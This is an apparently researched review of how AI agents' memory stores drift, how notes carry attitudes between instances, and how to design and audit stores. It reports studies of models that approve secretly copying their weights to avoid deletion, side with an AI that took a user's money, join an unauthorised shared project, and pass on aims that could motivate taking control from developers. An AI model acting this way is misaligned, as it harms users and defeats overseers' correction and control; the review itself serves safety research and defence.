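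The case for an attractor is stronger with lost instructions. A summariser that no longer has an instruction can't restore it except by a lucky guess, so a lost instruction usually stays lost. Many different sets of instructions can therefore end in the same state, a description of the task with no restrictions. The agent's actions then depend on the model's default behaviour. In the mailbox experiment, the agent still deleted nothing in 47 of the 75 sessions without the instruction. In practice, lost instructions can also return because users repeat themselves. Wang and colleagues suggest that real constraints survived more often than most of the artificial ones because agents sometimes restated them while working.

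Repeated rewriting seems to reduce varied experiences to one method, but the method differs between runs. The run on 19 puzzles ended with one note about frames. In a separate run on 250 puzzles, GPT-5.4 ended with two notes, both about finding the most common shape, and none about the other five puzzle families. The two runs used different puzzles and schedules, so the choice of method could reflect either chance or the order of the material.

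Zhang and colleagues also traced one note about frames through many updates. The wording of the main procedure barely changed, but the last step changed from mirroring the remaining objects to recolouring them, and then to moving them. These changes look more like repeated adjustments to the latest examples than a pull towards the model's expectations.

Another note does suggest such a pull. After 200 puzzles from all six families, the first entry in GPT-5 mini's store was advice to copy the grid before changing it. Programmers follow this rule in all sorts of work, and the model could have produced it without seeing any puzzles. But the researchers picked this note as an example of failure, so it can't show how common such notes are.

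The results on the 33 puzzles provide better evidence that the damage wasn't purely random. After ten rounds, GPT-5.4 solved 38.5% of them on average. If each run's failures had been spread randomly across the puzzles, the chance of missing a given puzzle ten times in a row would have been less than 1%, and every puzzle would probably have been solved at least once. Yet 13 never were, although GPT-5.4 had solved each of them at least half the time without memory. If each run built its own store, as Zhang and colleagues' description of the runs as "end-to-end" implies, GPT-5.4 kept failing on the same puzzles even with separately built stores. The model's own tendencies could cause this, but so could a fixed puzzle order, if later lessons always replaced the same earlier ones. Shuffling the puzzles before each run would distinguish the two explanations.

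## Testing whether attitudes and values are passed on

A model's test score falls when repeated rewriting damages its notes about puzzles. But a note can make later instances more suspicious of their managers, or more willing to skip a slow check, without lowering any score. Researchers testing whether attitudes pass from one instance to the next therefore have to decide what would count as evidence of an attitude.

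Three main things might be passed on. A *stated attitude* is an answer to a question, such as whether a company's rules are fair. A *choice in a task* is something the instance does while working, such as running or skipping a test. A *persistent goal* leads to similar choices in many unrelated tasks, even when no note mentions the subject and pursuing the goal has drawbacks.

Suppose the online shop's notes begin to include complaints about pointless reruns of the payment tests. The next instance might agree in a survey that the shop's rules are unreasonable but still run every test. Or it might skip the payment tests and handle everything else as before. A persistent goal would be a reasonable explanation only if the instance also began to avoid checks on refunds and address changes, which the notes never mention.

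It is easy to confuse stated attitudes with behaviour. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) had one copy of the small model Llama 3.1 8B try to make another copy's beliefs more extreme over 30 turns of conversation. In each conversation, the second copy played one of 3,309 people drawn from a US survey. The "behavioural" measures included how much money it would give to support the belief and how many hours a week it would spend thinking about it. These are still stated attitudes, because the model only said what it would do and had no money to give.

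That experiment involved deliberate persuasion, not drift, but it includes a useful check on whether a model simply gives higher numbers as a conversation goes on, whatever the question. Seckin and colleagues also asked about a related belief and an unrelated one. Answers about the related belief rose along with those about the target belief, while answers about the unrelated one stayed low and fairly stable. However, some of the related beliefs were close to paraphrases of the target. One pair was that satisfying jobs improve well-being and that meaningful work is essential for happiness. The result may therefore partly reflect consistent answers to similar questions.

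### Repetitive work and stated attitudes

Free Systems' *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, published in February 2026, describes an experiment that did involve notes. Free Systems is the lab of Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford. The researchers told each instance that it was "Worker C" on a team of four and asked it to summarise a technical document according to strict rules. They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and varied four things:

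- *Work.* A manager either accepted the summary quickly with clear feedback, or rejected adequate summaries for five or six rounds without explaining what was wrong.
- *Pay.* The four workers received equal credits, or unequal credits that depended on performance, on a coin flip, or on a preference for a human-operated system.
- *Management.* The manager was either respectful or curt.
- *Threats.* Half of the instances learned that poor performers might be "shut down and replaced".

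Each instance then rated its agreement with political statements on a scale from 1 to 7. After the repetitive work, models expressed less faith in the system's legitimacy, and the largest change was in agreement that society needs radical restructuring. Of the three models, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 also became more favourable to redistribution and labour unions, and more inclined to agree that AI companies owe their models fair treatment. Pay, management and threats had no large effect on any of the models.

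The average shift was between 2% and 5% of the scale, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points. Free Systems also reports the effect for Sonnet as 0.6 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider medium to large. Both figures can be right because Sonnet's answers varied little. A shift of 0.3 points is 0.6 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 0.5 points. If the answers follow bell-shaped distributions, a randomly chosen Sonnet session with repetitive work would show less faith in the system than a randomly chosen session with light work about 66% of the time, compared with 50% if the work had no effect.

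Instances in the repetitive condition did more work, but they also met unexplained rejections and ended up with a longer conversation in their context, so "overwork" may not be the cause. The rejections filled much of that conversation, whereas the instances learned about pay only once, after the task, which could explain why unfair pay seemed to matter so little. Adding a group that went through five or six rounds with a clear reason for each revision would separate the effects of repetition from those of arbitrary treatment.

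### What the notes passed on

In a smaller follow-up, instances went through the same conditions and then wrote notes for later instances. A new batch read the notes, did the light version of the work and answered the survey. On average, those that read notes written after repetitive work showed some of the same shift in attitudes, although their own manager had treated them well.

The request for a note probably encouraged this. Free Systems asked each instance to write two or three paragraphs for a future instance "working in a different setting", covering the most important things it had "noticed, learned, or realized". Details about the document or its rules would be of little use there, so the instance had reason to focus on general lessons about work. An ordinary skills file covers something narrower, such as how to produce a summary that passes. The experiment shows that notes can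 carry a change in attitude when the instructions leave room for it, but not how often ordinary task notes would do so.

Few of the notes mentioned politics, and nearly all described the working conditions. One Gemini 3 Pro note warned of systems that enforce rules arbitrarily. It advised the reader to look for ways to appeal and, if there were none, to "simply execute the task as given". A later instance could reasonably treat such a note as evidence about its employer. Similarly, a person who hears from a colleague that a manager rejected five good drafts without giving a reason can lose faith in the manager without adopting any of the colleague's values.

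Two extra kinds of note would help separate the explanations. One would list the events without comment, such as five rejections with no reasons given, and the other would express the frustration without mentioning the events. If the bare list shifted the survey answers as much as the original notes did, the readers would mainly be drawing conclusions from facts. A third group could read the same complaint about an unrelated company, to check whether any gloomy text has the same effect.

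The follow-up was also small. It added 320 sessions, which seem to be the ones with notes. If they were spread evenly over three models, two kinds of work, and writers and readers, each group would contain about 27 sessions. A difference of 0.6 standard deviations would then be just over twice its standard error. In any one model, chance could easily hide an inherited effect half that size, or make one appear where none exists.

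A more basic difficulty is that the models may have been role-playing. The instructions cast each instance as a worker, and the training data contain many complaints from people with bad jobs. Gilson (2026), in *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy*, quotes Hall's own interpretation that the grinding tasks led models to adopt the persona of a typical Reddit user who is sceptical of American capitalism. A reader's comment under a co-author's copy of *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* similarly argues that the models completed a familiar pattern without any change in preferences. The same reader thought that unreviewed text would be a problem under either interpretation.

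The result is still relevant if the readers are role-playing, since a note that reliably leads them to adopt a resentful persona could affect their work. But an instance playing a tired worker may drop the role when its instructions stop calling it a worker, whereas a persistent goal should remain. Repeating the follow-up with readers who aren't called workers would be a simple way to test this.

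Some of the models' writing also showed that they knew they were in a study, which is easy to guess when a political survey comes straight after a strange job. A model might then give the answers it thinks the experiment calls for. Free Systems' *Things Are Getting Stranger* describes a design for a different experiment that would help test for this. Some models hear nothing about being observed, others work under normal research conditions, and others learn that people will publish and review their reasoning. If the inherited shift differed a lot between these groups, the survey answers would be a poor guide to an instance's attitudes in ordinary work.

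Hall told Gilson that the lab still wanted to connect the attitudes to behaviour. An agent that summarises the news every day might express more hostility to capitalism in surveys without its summaries changing.

### One step of inheritance

The follow-up covered one generation of readers. It doesn't show whether these readers put the attitude into their own notes, so it can't show a trend across generations.

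A simple calculation shows how much depends on the missing step. Suppose a session of repetitive work lowers an instance's faith in the system by 0.3 points, and each reader takes on half of the shift in the note it inherits. If all later instances do light work, the shift falls to 0.15 points in the next generation, then to 0.075, and soon becomes negligible. If every instance does repetitive work, the inherited shift adds to the effect of each new session, and the total grows from 0.3 to 0.45 and then 0.525 points. But it never exceeds 0.6, twice the effect of a single session. In general, if readers inherit a fraction *k* of the shift, the limit is 1 / (1 − *k*) times the effect of one session. The shift would grow without limit, at least until it reached the end of the scale, only if readers took on all of it or more.

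A single generation gives at best a rough estimate of *k*, and *k* could change as the notes change. One also cannot predict the direction of drift from a model's initial opinions. *Physics of Agents* (2026) tracked groups of interacting agents, with no memory store, over eight rounds of discussion about political statements. The table shows the share of groups whose overall opinion leaned to the right.

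| Model | At the start | After eight rounds | Groups that switched from left to right | From right to left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n E4B | 75% | 96% | 23% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 52% | 67% | 33% | 18% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30% | 37% | 8% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | Slightly lower | 13% | 15% |

GPT-4o mini started on the left but moved right. With Qwen, about half of the groups changed sides, many of them against the overall trend, so a developer who followed a single group could easily have reached the wrong conclusion. Because these are small models that exchanged opinions directly instead of through notes, the results don't contradict the leftward shift after repetitive work, but they are a reason to distrust any general claim about which way a memory store's politics will shift.

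### Preferences that leak into other tasks

Choices in tasks are easier to score than attitudes if some choices are clearly worse. An agent acts by calling tools, and each call contains settings, such as how thoroughly to check data. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, tested whether memories about a user's private life affect such settings at work. In one example, the agent's memory records that the user skims novels, and the agent has to merge a large product catalogue. If it sets validation to "quick" instead of "comprehensive", it has applied the user's reading habit to the merge.

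The test used 105 scenarios in seven fields, including healthcare, finance and law. Each scenario came with five or six biased memories, which reflected a trait such as impatience, extreme thrift or comfort with risk, and a matching set of neutral memories. Models also did each task with neither set. The *degradation rate* is the share of important settings that became worse than in the run with neither set, as judged by fixed rules. Across eight models, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.83 with the biased memories and from 0.05 to 0.12 with the neutral ones. Extra text in the context therefore explains only a small part of the effect.

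Dabas and colleagues deliberately looked for the worst cases, so these rates don't estimate how often agents go wrong in normal use. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote each scenario and revised it over four attempts, using GPT-5.2's responses to increase the drift. The researchers kept the attempt with the strongest effect, once a person had checked that the memories were irrelevant to the task. Most of the other models drifted more than GPT-5.2, so the effect isn't just a quirk of that model.

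The memories and the tools also shared vocabulary, so a model might choose a setting called "quick" just because the memories said the user liked "quick" reads. To test this, the researchers gave each task the memories from a different scenario with the same trait but no shared terms. The effect remained at 85% of its original size for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4. Word overlap therefore accounted for more than half of GPT-5.4's drift, but both models still generalised from the trait itself.

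The researchers also looked at a model's internal activity as it chose a setting. In Llama 3.3 70B, the biased memories pushed this activity in the same direction as an explicit instruction to show the trait in every decision. The model seemed to treat a description of someone's habits partly as an instruction. Three common memory systems made this easier because they often removed the personal context when they stored a preference, leaving what looked like a general instruction. Claims lost their limits in a similar way in Zhan and colleagues' tests.

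Real tools have similar weak points. A scan of 6,062 public tools flagged 608 with settings that such memories might affect, such as whether a code repository is public or private. When the researchers ran the same worst-case search on 50 of the flagged tools, GPT-5.2 drifted with 42 of them, compared with 3 of 50 unflagged tools.

This is much better evidence about behaviour than a survey, but it covers only half of a generation, because the instances read memories and acted, and nobody measured what they would have written afterwards. An instance might merge the catalogue with quick validation and note that this worked. The next instance might then follow that precedent in another database, even though the note doesn't mention novels. To test this, researchers could remove the original memories after the first generation, keep only the notes that the instances wrote, and measure the degradation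 rate for several more generations.

### Restoring an old self-description

Some agents can read and edit a file that describes their character. If a developer finds that the file has changed, they can restore the old version. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested whether this repair works when the agent has collected memories since the change.

GPT-4.1 mini began with a description that emphasised caution and uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one that emphasised brief, decisive answers and let the agent collect memories. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories. Another model scored the agent's answers to five difficult requests, such as whether to install a security patch with incomplete information.

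| Self-description | Memories | Score for decisive style | Score for awareness of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | None | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive | None | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Decisive | Collected under this description | 7.0 | 3.8 |
| Cautious, restored | The same | 5.4 | 4.0 |

The share of the change that remained was (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0), or 0.68. Tallam calls this the *hysteresis ratio*, after the term for an effect that outlasts its cause.

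This result doesn't show that the edited description had a lasting effect on the agent's character. While the agent was collecting memories, users repeatedly expressed a preference for speed and confidence, which it could store. An agent that later reads those preferences and answers briskly may simply be doing what its users asked. The experiment didn't include an agent that met the same users but had the cautious description throughout. If that agent also scored 5.4, the temporary edit would have contributed nothing.

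Tallam then ran a pilot on GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, using ten tasks and automated measures of how far the answers moved. After Tallam restored the original self-description, the answers were still about 80% as far in meaning from the original answers as they had been with the edited description and the memories together. The memories were 50 technical questions and answers that Tallam had prepared in advance, and they did not depend on the self-description. The restored agent therefore read exactly what it would have read if nobody had edited the file, so the remaining distance must come from the 50 entries, not from the edit.

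The length of the answers supports this. GPT-4o mini's answers averaged 1,580 characters at the start and 575 with the restored description and the memories, which consisted of brief answers. At least part of the change probably came from the model imitating their short style.

Tallam presents both experiments as preliminary and points out that no condition both restored the description and cleared the memories, which would have amounted to starting afresh. Restoring one file can leave behaviour changed if the agent still reads others, and researchers can trace a change in behaviour to a particular file only by varying each file separately.

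### New beliefs and old values

A value can also have different effects after an agent learns something new. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, gives the example of an agent that values being helpful and harmless to people. If it concludes that some AIs count as people and stores that conclusion, it may apply the same value very differently from then on. A reviewer who searches the memory store for dangerous goals may find only a claim about what the word "people" means.

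In 2026, a researcher tried something similar with the open model Qwen3-32B, using the invented fact that in 2027 a prestigious research group would find the most advanced language models to be moral persons. The researcher trained one copy of the model on 6,903 invented documents about this finding and gave another copy only a summary in its prompt, which is much closer to reading a note. Both then answered 50 questions about an AI that had taken money from its user because it considered its work degrading and unpaid. The original model almost never sided with the AI. The trained copy sided with it in 38% of its answers, and the copy with the summary did so even more often.

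In longer simulated conversations, the effect depended on the subject. When asked about AI welfare, the trained copy called itself a moral person and approved of secretly copying its weights to avoid deletion. It applied the finding to itself, though the finding covered only certain other systems. But it behaved much like the original model in five workplace scenarios, such as a request to delete another AI's memory or a chance to pay an AI that complained about its job.

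There were only about five conversations per scenario, and the copy with the summary took part in none of them. Still, the results show why the three kinds of evidence need separate tests. The new belief had a large effect on stated attitudes but little effect on choices in tasks where nobody mentioned the moral status of AI. It is too early to call this a persistent goal.

Herd also expects that an agent that reflects on its values and remembers its conclusions may make those values more consistent over time, which he calls "value crystallization". The resulting values could be better or worse than the original mixture and might depend heavily on which conclusions the agent reached first. In the terms used for notes, the question is whether values have one attractor or several. Herd points out that researchers could already study this with simple memory systems in text-based worlds. They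 would need chains that start with different conclusions.

### Values that motivate their own transmission

Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025) argues that long-term aims are especially likely to end up in notes because, unlike most attitudes, they give an instance a reason to pass them on. An instance that wants to influence the future will want later instances to share its aims. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, gives the example of an AI that occasionally objects to how its developer treats AI systems. It usually does nothing of consequence about this, but once in a while it leaves a prominent note for later instances. The concern could eventually become strong and common enough to motivate an attempt to take control from the developer. Tests before release could miss the problem because the aim would still be rare then, and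 because testers can't reproduce the long history of a memory store in real use.

An aim of this kind spreads only if each note that contains it leads, on average, to more than one later note that contains it. That average is the number of instances that read the note, multiplied by the share of them that adopt the aim and by the number of notes each adopter then writes about it. Suppose 100 instances read a note and 2% adopt its aim. If adopters write an average of 0.3 notes about the aim, each note leads to 0.6 others, and the aim dies out. If every adopter writes one, each note leads to two others, and the aim spreads. A wish to influence later instances can lead adopters to write enough notes for the aim to spread, even if it doesn't make the original note more convincing.

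Rarity offers little protection against notes that spread if such notes keep appearing. A note that leads to an average of 1.1 others in a store of constant size has the same 10% advantage as in the earlier example of selection. By the same formula, a single such note takes over in about 18% of runs, whether the store holds 20 notes or 200. If ten such notes appear independently, the chance that at least one takes over is 86%.

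However, rewriting can easily cancel a 10% advantage. If each rewrite removes the aim from a share *u* of the notes, the aim spreads only if 1.1 × (1 − *u*) is greater than 1, so a loss of just over 9% per rewrite is enough to stop it. The summaries in Wang, Zhang and colleagues' experiments lost most of the instructions they were supposed to keep, which suggests that a stray aim would often disappear too. A note that stays in the store unchanged avoids this risk, and a note that its author has made prominent might avoid it too.

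Some of the separate premises have better evidence than others. We don't know how often such aims arise in ordinary work. Survey answers shifted only slightly after repetitive work, and few of the resulting notes mentioned politics, let alone plans for influence. An ambitious task or long reflection might be more likely to produce such aims, but nobody has measured how often either produces a lasting one.

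There is more evidence that readers can take up what a note contains. In the tool experiments, models applied stored preferences far outside their proper context, even when nobody was trying to persuade them. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) found that aligned agents sometimes took up goals left by earlier agents the researchers had deliberately misaligned. But the argument holds only if readers also write further notes that keep the aim going, and do so when researchers haven't planted it.

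Redwood Research acknowledged in 2025 that the risk was speculative and that no clear examples existed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) has since documented a case in which many separate runs took up a shared, unauthorised project through written messages. Those runs worked together on a project for several days, which is different from a value spreading across unrelated tasks for months.

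Critics of Redwood's argument reply that training is a much stronger form of selection than anything that happens to notes. Training adjusts the weights directly over a huge number of attempts, so if it hasn't produced an AI that seeks power, a weaker process that can only change text seems unlikely to. The weights also stay frozen as notes are passed on. A model trained to refuse harmful plans therefore reads each note with that training intact, and most rewriting should pull the text back towards ordinary, harmless content. On this view, text that turns such a model into a consistent schemer would be hard to find even for someone looking for it.

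The longer an aim takes to produce a benefit, the more slowly selection can favour it. A habit that helps an instance finish today's task can be selected for every day, or 365 times a year, while an aim that helps only after six months can be selected for twice a year. Notes that spread quickly for short-term reasons may therefore displace notes with long-term aims before those aims bring any advantage.

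Defenders of the argument answer that long-term thinking comes more naturally in deployment than in training. Almost nothing an AI does in training matters after the exercise ends, whereas a working agent's code and notes remain, and a later instance will continue the project. An agent that cares about the project then has an ordinary reason to care what its successors want. Many memory stores also develop in parallel, which gives unusual aims more chances to appear. The protection from frozen weights also depends on memory being text. It may weaken or disappear if future agents store memories in a form that people can't read, or learn by updating their weights.

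The two sides expect different things to spread first. If selection on notes mostly favours the same faults as training, memory stores should fill with sloppy shortcuts and tricks for passing tests well before they contain any plans for influence. Developers can count both kinds of note in existing stores. If notes about influence became more common in a store while shortcuts did not, that would be evidence for Redwood's side.

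## Designing and maintaining a store that drifts less

A memory store has to keep enough of its history for developers to count its notes about influence or trace a bad rule to the session that produced it. Developers have to decide what to keep unedited, who may write to the store, when to consolidate notes, how to label them, how to retire old ones and when to start again. Experiments support some of the possible measures, while others rest only on reasoning. Almost all of them lose some useful knowledge, slow the system down or cost money.

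### What to keep raw

In Zhang and colleagues' puzzles and Liu's invented worlds, models that could go back to the raw records usually did better than models that had only rewritten notes. *Springdrift* (2026) describes an agent system that adds each event to the end of a file, changes and deletes nothing in normal operation, and works out the current state of its memory by replaying the entries in order. A developer can trace any stored fact to the step that created it.

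A full record soon becomes too long for an instance to read. If each session leaves a record of 20,000 tokens and an agent runs ten sessions a day, five days of records would fill a context of a million tokens, leaving no room for the task. Recall gets worse well before that point. Springdrift loads only the last 30 days into its fast index by default, although its files go back further. In such a system, instances rarely see older evidence unless something points them to it.

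A reasonable compromise is to keep the full log outside the context and give each note a reference to the passages that support it. The developer then has to keep those passages for as long as the note exists, which can be awkward if a customer wants personal data in them deleted.

### Who may write

The loosest policy, which lets every instance add, edit and delete notes, did worse than any of the restricted versions in Zhang and colleagues' comparison of update rules. A more cautious default is to let working instances only add notes and leave the editing to a separate job or a person, though a wrong note then stays in place until that job or person corrects it.

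Developers can also limit which sources a model uses for a request. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) records who made each statement and passes a claim to the model only if its source has enough authority for the request. A product review can be used to answer a question about what the review said, but not to decide which product a company should adopt. Compared with using the same store unfiltered, the filter lowered accuracy on questions about long conversations from 64.9% to 61.3% with GPT-5.6 Terra and from 58.4% to 54.6% with GPT-4o mini.

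A store can keep doubtful notes instead of deleting them. *MemGuard* (2026) gives each note a confidence rating and links to any notes that conflict with it, and keeps uncertain lessons out of the active set. A lesson from a dubious attempt can then serve as a warning rather than as instructions to follow. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) filters and rewords notes only when an instance reads them. The stored text stays the same, so a developer can undo a bad filter.

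*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* proposes a check that rejects any new note that contradicts a protected set of core facts. The paper acknowledges that legitimate updates, such as a customer's new address, can contradict stored facts too. A strict check would also protect early mistakes and slow down every write.

The last option is human review, which Anthropic offers for the output of dreams. People in Ghafouri and Ferrara's studies found drifted texts more credible than the originals, so a reviewer who sees only the new version will have trouble catching errors. Showing the old note, the new note and the supporting passage side by side should help, though this is an inference, and comparing them takes a good deal of the reviewer's time.

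### When to consolidate, and from what source

Experiments favour consolidating memory rarely, in large batches, and from the raw records rather than earlier summaries. But an agent that works every day can't reread its whole history each time. In March 2026, *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* proposed that the agent use an ordinary, editable memory while the system also adds every observation to a log that nobody can alter. After every *N* rewrites of the memory, a reconciliation step would correct it against the log.

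If each rewrite adds an error of at most *ε*, the total error after *T* rewrites can reach *T* × *ε*. A correction every *N* rewrites keeps the error below about *N* × *ε*, plus whatever error the correction leaves behind. Over 1,000 rewrites, a correction every 20 lowers the limit from 1,000*ε* to about 20*ε* plus that remaining error.

The paper doesn't test this. It gives a proof sketch and hypotheses for others to test, such as that drift will level off with reconciliation and keep growing roughly linearly without it. The proof assumes the hardest part, that reconciliation always brings the memory back to within a fixed distance of the truth. That distance could be large, since the models in Liu and Zhao's study accepted most unsupported notes even when given the relevant conversation.

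Chains with a strong pull also change mostly in the early rewrites, not at a steady rate. In the earlier example of the 30-minute test run, the average estimate moves two-thirds of the way to the expected value within five rewrites, and the expressions of doubt in Ghafouri and Ferrara's news report disappeared even faster. A correction every 20 rewrites would come too late for both. It is better to measure how fast a store's own notes change in test chains and choose *N* from that.

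Liu's experiments and those of Zhang and colleagues support going back to the record, but their records were short enough to read in full. Neither team tested the proposed cycle, in which a store drifts for a while and a model then repairs it from a log too long to read at once.

### Origin, date and certainty

According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), the dominant consolidation methods discard where a fact came from, so an agent can't name the source when someone challenges the fact. Better instructions help. When Zhan and colleagues required models to keep a claim that the user had never endorsed, the models recorded it with too much authority in 55.8% of cases. This fell to 9.9% when the instructions also asked them to record who made the claim, how uncertain it was and any endorsement of it, and the models kept almost as many of the claims.

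Separate labels worked better than wording in the note. A correct label for the claim's authority cut the rate of unauthorised actions from 50.3% to 5.8%, and adding wording about the source cut it to 2.7%. Permitted actions rose slightly, from 49.4% to 53.9%. A general warning that memories may be unreliable cut both kinds of action to about 26%, so it made the models act less often but didn't help them distinguish permitted actions from unauthorised ones.

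Those labels were correct by design. Zhan and colleagues also built a complete system in which a model identified the message behind each note and a fixed rule turned the speaker into a label. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 in 350 cases to none, while permitted ones went from 139 to 140, so the labels had almost no effect on usefulness here. Labels can't restore information the writer left out, though, and consolidation had dropped 94 of the 350 authorised claims.

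Dates also belong in a separate field that a program fills in. In Liu and Zhao's tests, most notes had the wrong date after four rounds of consolidation, so dates kept in the text are unreliable. Recording certainty is harder to automate. A note with counts, such as "two timeouts, one successful rerun, code not checked", gives a later instance more information than "probably harmless", and a reviewer can check the counts against the log.

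Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose that the software around the model should log every write and consolidation in a form the model can't alter. Each record includes the source passages, the writer, the label and any entries that the new one replaces. In their prototype, each record took about 15 microseconds and 500 bytes. In 120 simulated runs with planted faults, the records identified the step that caused the fault 98.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% for a log of tool calls alone. Without the links from each text to its sources, the figure fell to 48.3%. Shah and Kathrotia chose the kinds of faults their records were designed to catch, so real failures will probably be harder to trace, but the links still look like the most valuable part of the records.

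### Retiring old notes

A store that keeps every note active can be worse than no store. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent that chooses tools for a series of tasks. A store that only added notes was useful while the same tools kept working. After the correct tool changed without notice, the agent succeeded in 21.0% of tasks with that store, 30.9% with no memory, and 95.0% with a method that withdraws contradicted notes from use. The results were nearly the same when the tasks involved real files.

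A store that replaced old entries with new ones also scored 21.0%, because it recorded only successes. The agent kept following the old advice and failing, so it had no successes to record. Zhou and colleagues' method also counts failures. Once a note has at least three recent outcomes and a success rate below 34%, the system moves it to an archive. Developers can inspect archived notes, which can also return to use.

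Simple programs made the choices in these simulations, so the results show what happens when an agent follows its notes, not how often a language model would do so. In general, a store helps only if its useful notes raise the success rate by more than its outdated notes lower it. For example, if an instance sees an outdated note in 60% of its tasks, follows it half the time and always fails when it does, the note lowers its success rate by up to 30 percentage points.

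Zhou and colleagues also tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on questions about facts that had changed. It was right 58.3% of the time with an append-only store and 89.0% with either replacement or withdrawal. They did not test it without memory. In a separate stream of changing user preferences, the best version of their method tested new notes before using them but did no better overall than an agent with no memory.

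Old versions may be harmless if the reader can tell which is newest. Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, tested this with 468 real facts that had changed, such as which team an athlete plays for. Two stores returned the same statement first for every question, and that statement was current 98.9% of the time. One store also returned older versions below it.

| Model that answered | Old versions included, no dates | Old versions removed, no dates | Old versions included, with dates | Old versions removed, with dates |
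|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32.7% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 68.4% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 97.2% |

Showing the year next to each statement closed nearly all of the gap. Of the measures in this section with good experimental support, this is the easiest to adopt, but it depends on correct dates, and the store that kept old versions needed about twice as many entries. The facts tested were also short and had clear answers, whereas a note like "Rerun the payment tests" may go out of date without any newer note to contradict it.

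Removing old versions is also risky, because the system must recognise that two notes are about the same thing. Murshed tried a method that looked for a person's or organisation's full name. It returned the current fact 97.2% of the time when every statement used the full name, but only 16.9% when later statements used short forms. In another test, Qwen2.5 14B decided which stored facts to delete, and it removed some about people and organisations that the new statement didn't mention. The search then found no version of 13.3% of the facts. Marking notes as outdated is safer than deleting them, because a mistake can be reversed.

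Search must also use the mark. Graphiti, a memory system in commercial use, correctly marked most outdated facts in Murshed's tests, but its default search ignored the marks. When Murshed put the facts still marked as valid first, the share of correct answers rose from 59.3% to 89.3%.

### When to reset

If a store has drifted too far to repair, a developer can restore an earlier version or delete it. In *ChronoMem*, Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026) save a snapshot of the whole store after every write. They tested whether an agent could answer questions as if later events had never happened. Qwen2.5 7B scored 38.5% for overlap with the correct answers when they restored a snapshot, and 2.8% when they left the memory unchanged and told the model to disregard later information. The models were small, but the result is a good reason not to rely on adding a note that tells the model to ignore other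 notes.

Finding the right snapshot was much less reliable. When users described the version they wanted in ordinary language, the system's first choice was correct for 20.5% of requests on one benchmark and 33.4% on the other. Developers should choose snapshots by date or version number where they can, and should copy the current store before restoring one. Su and colleagues' system discards later versions when it restores an earlier one, and those versions may be the best evidence of what went wrong.

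A reset has to cover everything that instances read, including memories like those Tallam kept when restoring an agent's self-description. Leftover data can also be less visible than a file. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which internal data that the server kept from an abandoned attempt changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases.

Redwood Research suggests deleting long-term memory periodically, even when nobody has found a problem. It also suggests keeping several independent stores, running some instances without memory, and giving instances less context. These measures all limit how far an unwanted aim can spread, but they also discard or withhold useful knowledge. Liu's chains were still improving after eight generations, so resetting them every four would have prevented some of that improvement. With five separate stores, a lesson from one customer's session reaches only a fifth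 of the instances.

Redwood also recommends keeping memory in readable text so people can audit it. Other formats might work better, which would put developers who insist on text at a disadvantage. Even in text, a model might convey something that a reader wouldn't notice. Redwood's case for these measures rests on reasoning, and it expects research on them to become more productive once models make better use of long-term memory.

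### The same questions with and without the store

Whatever the design, developers need to know whether the store is changing behaviour. The most direct check is to ask an agent the same questions with and without the store. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Remembering More, Risking More*, testing office assistants at several points as their memories grew. At each point, they used a read-only copy of the memory so that the test questions couldn't end up in the notes.

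A simple count of unsafe replies over time is misleading. One assistant worked through 1,867 emails from an Enron employee's mailbox, all from before the company collapsed. Its unsafe replies increased over the months, but so did those of an assistant without memory, because the emails themselves had become more sensitive. In tests with fixed questions and frozen copies, unsafe replies still increased because of memory. In one example, a summary merged two employees' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, into a range, and the assistant then promised a third employee £20,000.

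Al-Tawaha and colleagues attribute an unsafe reply to memory if the matching reply without memory is safe and the unsafe content can be traced to a stored note. Tracing the content is important because the two replies can differ by chance. If an agent gave unsafe replies at random 10% of the time, with or without memory, 9% of pairs would have an unsafe reply with memory and a safe one without. Another 9% would show the opposite pattern, so a developer should also count the pairs where memory seems to help.

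### A worked check

Suppose the online shop's developer writes 100 questions, such as what to do when the payment tests fail twice. Without the store, 90 answers are acceptable. With it, 80 are. If these were two unrelated sets of answers, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.05

or 5 points. A difference of 10 points is then two standard errors, and the 95% range runs from about 0 to 20 points. The store might be doing serious damage or almost none.

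But the two sets aren't unrelated, because they answer the same questions. Some questions are hard either way and say nothing about the store. What matters is how many answers changed. Let *b* be the number of questions that only the agent without the store answered acceptably, and *c* the number that only the agent with it did. For *n* questions, the standard error of the difference is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

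If *b* is 12 and *c* is 2, the standard error is 3.6 points. A store with no effect would produce a split at least that uneven only 1.3% of the time. If *b* is 18 and *c* is 8, the difference is still 10 points but the standard error is 5 again, so pairing gains nothing. Pairing helps only to the extent that the same questions tend to have the same outcome in both conditions.

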